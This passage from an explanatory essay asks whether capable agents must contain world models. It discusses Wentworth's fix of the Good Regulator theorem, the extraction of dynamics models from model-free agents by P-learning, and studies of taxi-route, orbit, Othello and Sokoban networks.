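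In a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued that the theorem's central claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. A regulator that sees the state and copies it would also count as a model.

A commenter on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* added that low entropy isn't always good. If streets tend to fill with rubbish and cleaning them works only sometimes, a regulator that does nothing gets the most predictable outcome. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby used "good" to mean regular, and never claimed that low entropy was desirable. This reply defends their definition but makes the theorem less relevant to agents with goals.

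Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that both this theorem and a related principle from control theory define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems which don't use one. The 2025 theorem avoids part of this problem, because its model has to match the real transition probabilities and a constant policy breaks the regret limit. But the table agent shows that the theorem's notion of containing a model is still permissive.

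### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some data about the system instead of its exact state, and has it maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state given the data and thrown the data away. However, it need not actually do this. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows the outcome to be partly random.)

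To show that the regulator must keep these probabilities, Wentworth adds a delay and a limit on memory. The regulator sees the data, keeps a summary and loses the rest. It learns which task it faces only after that, and it has to act on the summary and the task alone.

Suppose the robot reads a machine's maintenance log in the morning and can keep only a short note. Depending on the log, the probability that the gear is at fault, rather than the belt, is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, and the four cases are equally common. If the afternoon's task is always to bring the part more likely to be at fault, the note needs only one bit, because the robot brings a belt in the first two cases and a gear in the other two.

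Now suppose the robot will choose in the afternoon between a fixed payment and a spare gear, which is worth 1 if the gear is at fault and nothing otherwise. The payment may be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75, and the robot doesn't know in the morning which.

| Probability that the gear is at fault | Payment of 0.3 | Payment of 0.5 | Payment of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | payment | payment | payment |
| 0.4 | gear | payment | payment |
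| 0.6 | gear | gear | payment |
| 0.9 | gear | gear | gear |

Every row is different, so an optimal robot needs four notes, or two bits of memory. If two logs give the same probability, the best choices are also the same, so a robot that stores as little as possible writes the same note for both. Its notes therefore match the probabilities one to one.

Wentworth proves this in general. The proof assumes that for any two sets of data that imply different probabilities, the possible tasks include at least one on which the best action differs. The smallest summary that allows optimal action then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the data. The proof relies heavily on uncertainty about the task, much as the 2025 theorem relies on a range of goals and Nayebi's proof relies on lotteries.

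The repair also relies on idealizations. The regulator must be exactly optimal, which again assumes unlimited computation, and its summary must contain no unnecessary information. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that there is a single best way to act and, as Wentworth notes in the comments, that each variable has finitely many values.

The model in this result also differs from the one in the 2025 theorem because it gives probabilities for the system's state, not for the effects of actions. For the result to cover those effects, we have to treat the unknown transition probabilities as part of the system, the training data as the morning's log and the network's weights as the note. Wentworth expects the result could apply to most neural network architectures, but says each would need careful work to match its parts to those in the proof.

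Relaxing the limit on memory weakens the conclusion only slightly. A robot that keeps the entire log can still recover the probabilities from it, along with everything else in the log. Relaxing optimality weakens the conclusion more. If the robot writes the same note for 0.6 and 0.9, it errs in only one of the 12 combinations of log and payment. If all 12 are equally likely, it loses about 2% of the best achievable payoff, and it needs only 1.5 bits on average instead of two. An agent under pressure to save memory could therefore discard real knowledge and still perform almost as well.

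### Does limited memory force a model?

Storing a separate policy for every goal soon takes more space than storing a model. According to Harwood and colleagues, an optimal policy for one reward function takes about 46 bits in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At seven bits for each of the 2,000 transition probabilities, a model takes 14,000 bits, as much as about 300 policies. If each action has only five possible results, storing those results and their probabilities takes about 4,200 bits, or about 90 policies. Using the model also requires a planning program, but the same program works for every environment of this kind.

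Limited time favours storing the policies instead. Looking up an action in a stored policy takes one step, while planning from the model might take several hundred passes through its 2,000 probabilities. A network that has to answer quickly may therefore do best by storing actions for common goals and planning only for unusual ones.

If the goals are varied enough for the policies to determine the model, any store of those policies must hold at least as much information as the model. A model and a planner are also enough to produce the policies. Leaving aside rounding, the smallest store of the policies therefore exceeds the smallest store of the model by at most the length of the planning program. An agent that used as little memory as possible would have room for hardly anything besides the model and the planner.

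However, this result still concerns the amount of information, not its form. A compressed file contains every word of a text, but nobody can read the words until a program unpacks it. Wentworth's result has the same limit, since any one-to-one encoding of the probabilities satisfies it. Nayebi's proof that the memories of two minimal agents must match, up to relabelling, is limited in the same way. In the comments on the 2021 post, Wentworth treats the question of when a regulator's model mirrors its environment's structure as a separate and more promising line of work.

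An informal post, *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, tries to go further, starting with an agent that stores good responses to a limited number of situations and adapts them to similar ones. This method fails if most new situations are too different from anything in memory, so the post concludes that some part of the agent has to model the world. It does not conclude that the agent must also plan, because the agent might calculate an action directly from its model without searching through possible plans.

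I agree with this argument that limited memory rules out large tables in a varied world. But that doesn't make a model the only alternative, because some short rules work in an unlimited number of situations. One such rule is "keep pressing until the machine starts", which contains no estimate of the button's chance of success.

### Whether "contains" is the right word

The theorem in "General agents contain world models" doesn't establish that an agent has a part that works as a model, though the title suggests this to most readers. The informal explainer for Harwood and colleagues' paper, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, is more cautious. It describes a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Someone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can work out which boxes contain it. The information in the mouse's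 actions must have some counterpart inside the mouse, but the explainer stresses that this is far from showing that the counterpart deserves to be called a world model.

Richens and colleagues argue in their conclusion that a sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The activations determine the agent's choices, which in turn determine the model, so the activations must contain the information in the model. This claim is correct if it refers to the activations across all the questions an observer might ask.

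The model need not be present whenever the agent acts. To recover the whole 20-state model with 20-trial bets, an observer asks about 10,000 questions, and each answer is a single choice between two openings. While the network processes one question, its activations need to carry only that choice. The weights must contain enough information to produce all 10,000 answers, but the network may never combine that information.

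## What has been recovered from trained neural networks

Experiments can show whether an observer can assemble a usable model from a trained network, even where no theorem guarantees it. The best evidence that this is possible comes from Letcher and colleagues' study of model-free agents, which learn from reward without building an explicit model of their environment. Studies of networks that predict routes or orbits seem to provide evidence against it, because some of these networks predict almost perfectly but get the underlying structure wrong.

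### Working backwards from values

Letcher and colleagues call their method P-learning because it reverses Q-learning, a standard way to train model-free agents. Q-learning adjusts the agent's value estimates until the value of each action matches the reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. P-learning keeps the value estimates fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment until they match.

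Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a charger, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot values a step to the left at 0.81. If the step earns no reward, the square it leads to must be worth 0.81/0.9, or 0.9. If only one square is worth 0.9, an observer can conclude that the step leads there. If several squares are worth 0.9 because they are equally far from the charger, the observer needs the robot's values for another goal to tell them apart.

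In a continuous environment there are too many states to compare one by one, so the candidate model is a small neural network. The observer trains it by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a random state, a random action and one of the agent's training goals.
2. Use the candidate model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward at the predicted state to the discounted value that the agent gives that state.
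4. Compare the sum with the agent's value for the original action, and adjust the candidate model to reduce the difference.

The agent's own network never changes, and the fitting needs no further contact with the environment. It took less than ten seconds per agent.

The method assumes that the observer knows the reward functions and the discount factor, and that the agent sees the full state. If there are too few goals to determine the dynamics, many models fit the values equally well, and the one the method finds depends on its starting guess.

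Value estimates also contain more information than choices do. Suppose an episode consists of one press of the reset button, with a reward of 1 if the machine starts. A well-trained agent values the press at 0.3, which is the transition probability. An observer who saw only that the agent preferred the button to the horn would learn that the button was better, but not how often it worked. P-learning can therefore succeed on agents whose choices alone would reveal much less.

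### An arm, a car and a maze

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints that must bring its fingertip to a target. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four targets, all one unit from the centre, although the arm can reach two units. Their theorem for this kind of task would require infinitely many goals. Even so, the extracted model predicted changes in the joints' angles and speeds with a normalised squared error of 0.00012.

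The agents' values were much less accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57. The model could be better than the values probably because P-learning only compares values with each other. If an agent undervalues everything by 20%, both sides of the equation shrink by the same proportion wherever the reward is zero, so the same next state still fits.

The model's low error could be misleading on its own, because the joints move little in a single step and the candidate model starts out predicting almost no change. Planning is a harder test. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies only in the extracted model, for three goals the agent had never practised: a fingertip position at full stretch, a particular pair of joint angles, and a speed of 2 in both joints. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulator. The speed result is the most striking, because the agent's own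 goals concerned only position and the model was fitted using speeds between −1 and 1.

The training may have been more varied than the figure of four goals suggests. The agents started from random joint angles and speeds and learned with hindsight replay, which in its usual form also treats places the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals.

Letcher and colleagues then varied the size of the agent's network, using 42 combinations of depth and width with ten runs each. Agents with higher returns had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. Policies trained on unseen goals in an agent's extracted model also tended to earn higher returns when the agent itself did, with a rank correlation of +0.95. The linear correlation between return and model error was weaker, at −0.82, so model error fell consistently as return rose, but by less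 regular amounts.

This sweep also works as a control. The same fitting procedure yielded poor models from weak agents, so the procedure alone cannot have produced the accurate ones. But all 42 kinds of agent had the same four goals, so the correlations can't show whether more goals lead to a better model.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model recovered from an agent trained on four positions had a normalised error of 0.0067, and policies trained in that model transferred to new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. The model recovered from a second agent, trained on four speeds, had an error of 0.0072. The two models differed by only 0.00017.

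Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. However, if the two models' errors had been independent, the models would have differed by about 0.014, the sum of those errors. They differed by much less, so nearly all of the error was common to both, which suggests it came from something they shared, such as the network design or the fitting procedure. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence about what each agent had learned.

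The clearest failures came from the grid of four rooms, where values for one goal no longer determined the dynamics once wind could push the agent sideways. In the version with teleporting squares, 20 goals were enough, far fewer than the 68 (one for each square) that the general theorem requires. But only four squares teleport the agent, each to 16 possible destinations, so most of this environment is simpler than the theorem allows for.

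Letcher and colleagues also made the procedure's task easier in these grids. In the windy version, they gave it the constraint that a move can end only in the same square or a neighbouring one. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to the rewards so that no two squares would look alike. They have not tested P-learning on very large finite environments.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

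An older experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give turn-by-turn directions between two intersections. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

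All three scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of intersections it had not seen together. A simple classifier could identify the current intersection from each network's activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks' directions fitted any consistent map. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they reach different places, it should identify continuations that are possible from only one of them. The table gives scores on both tests, where 1 is perfect, and the share of journeys that stayed valid when random legal turns replaced some of the network's own.

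| Training routes | Treats the same place alike | Tells places apart | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's directions, and even this map had streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others. Correct directions with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

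### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions.

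They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five didn't contain distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law from its outputs.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the transformer was given only positions. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which is very hard to infer from positions because it barely affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. But the difficulty of inferring mass can't explain the whole failure, because the transformer also did not capture regularities that hold for every planet: gravity always points towards the sun and weakens with distance in the same way.

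Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reproduce the whole board. The reproduced boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones often had exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had apparently kept little information about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

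### Why these networks are not counterexamples

The taxi network comes closest to the agents in the theorems, because it receives a destination and chooses turns. However, the theorems require success on goals that together test every transition, including streets that no sensible driver would use. The shortest-path network fell far short of this, completing 8% of journeys when one turn in ten was replaced, although a route to the destination always existed.

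The 2025 theorem would lead us to expect the network's failure. A turn at a given intersection always has the same result, so the theorem's error bound for that transition is zero at any regret below 100%. A network with a wrong map should therefore fail completely at some goals. The network also had a harder task than the theorem's agent, because it had to work out its location from the list of turns.

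Vafa and colleagues prove a related result about prediction. If a network allows exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence, it must have recovered the whole underlying structure, but being right almost every time guarantees very little. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full, a program that always treats all seven columns as open is right in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board at all. Average regret has the same weakness, since a low average can hide failures in the few cases that require real knowledge.

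The orbit network takes no actions, so it doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. It could predict the next state, so it had a very good world model in the narrow sense that the 2025 theorem uses, but it lacked the law that explains those predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why the transformer failed, makes the same distinction between Kepler's geometric description of orbits and Newton's account of their cause.

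The 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt guarantees causal knowledge only in agents that cope with changes to their environment. The orbit network never had to predict what would happen if gravity weakened or something pushed a planet. A network that had to steer a spacecraft to many different targets would need to model how a push changes an orbit, and predicting the motion of undisturbed planets does not test whether a network can do this.

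### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free network that plays it well. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and it updates that memory three times before each move.

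Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their outputs traced whole routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they turned out to be blocked.

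To find out whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They then altered the activations to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route 90% to 99% of the time when walking and 56% to 81% of the time when pushing the box. With random alterations of similar size, it took the long route 28% to 34% of the time when walking and 4% to 32% when pushing.

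The agent also seemed to use extra time to plan. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, the routes in its activations predicted its later actions better. During training, these routes became readable around the time the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

This is good evidence that a network without an explicit model can learn to plan, which is more than the 2025 theorem claims for any agent. That theorem doesn't cover Sokoban, because some pushes can't be undone. But the classifiers recover the agent's predictions along its intended route, which doesn't show that it could predict the result of every possible action. The board-shaped memory may also have made planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn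 to plan in a generic environment.

### Language-model agents

Most tests of language models have measured what they predict when prompted. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

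*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* asked a language model to predict the results of moving simulated blocks. With five blocks, a planner that considered every action earned an average reward of 0.79, while one that considered only the actions the language model had listed as feasible earned 1.56. With seven blocks, the figures were −0.84 and 0.21. All four figures are averages over four runs. They don't isolate the quality of the predictions, because having fewer actions to consider also makes the planner's search easier.

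In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained language models to predict what an environment returns after an agent acts. The training data included more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phone apps and other software. On the team's own benchmark, these models predicted environments better than existing frontier models. Training on prediction first also improved later performance on seven benchmarks for agents. That improvement suggests that ordinary training leaves language-model agents with more to learn about their environments, but the team didn't try to extract a world model from an agent's choices.

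We found no published experiment that gives a large trained agent the theorem's either-or goals and recovers transition probabilities from its answers, although these are the agents people most want to apply the method to. Richens and colleagues ran the method on agents that planned with an explicit learned model, and Lu and colleagues used agents that planned over a table of estimated probabilities.

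An evaluator could also ask a language model for the probability directly and compare its answer with its choices. Suppose an agent said a command fails 10% of the time but bet as though the rate were 30%. If the true rate were 30%, the agent's choices would have revealed knowledge that its answer did not.

### Breadth or accuracy

Accuracy on one objective doesn't predict a good world model. The shortest-path network and the orbit network were nearly perfect at their tasks, but neither had learned the structure behind them.

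Variety in training seems to help a lot. The random-walk network had more data than the others, but this probably doesn't explain its advantage. The varied-traffic network was about 17 times larger than the shortest-path network and trained on about 14 times as much text, but it handled detours no better. The random-walk network was the same size as the varied-traffic network and trained on less than three times as much text, and it handled nearly all detours.

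Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on artificial games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, even though both looked similar by the usual measures. Ghosh's finding that randomised demonstrations produce more accurate models also fits. But in all three cases, the data varied in the range of actions and situations it covered. For example, a random walk through Manhattan covers more streets than a shortest path without pursuing more goals.

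The evidence on goals themselves is weaker. In the four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered better models from agents with more goals, but each extra goal also gave the observer another set of values to read, so the agents with one goal may have learned just as much about the wind. In Reacher, model accuracy rose with performance even though the number of goals stayed the same.

A cleaner test would give identical networks the same amount of experience, spread over the same states and actions, and vary only the number of training goals. The observer would then read the same number of values from every agent, or offer every agent the same bets. If the agents trained on more goals still yielded better models when all agents performed equally well on a shared goal, the number of goals would be the likely cause.
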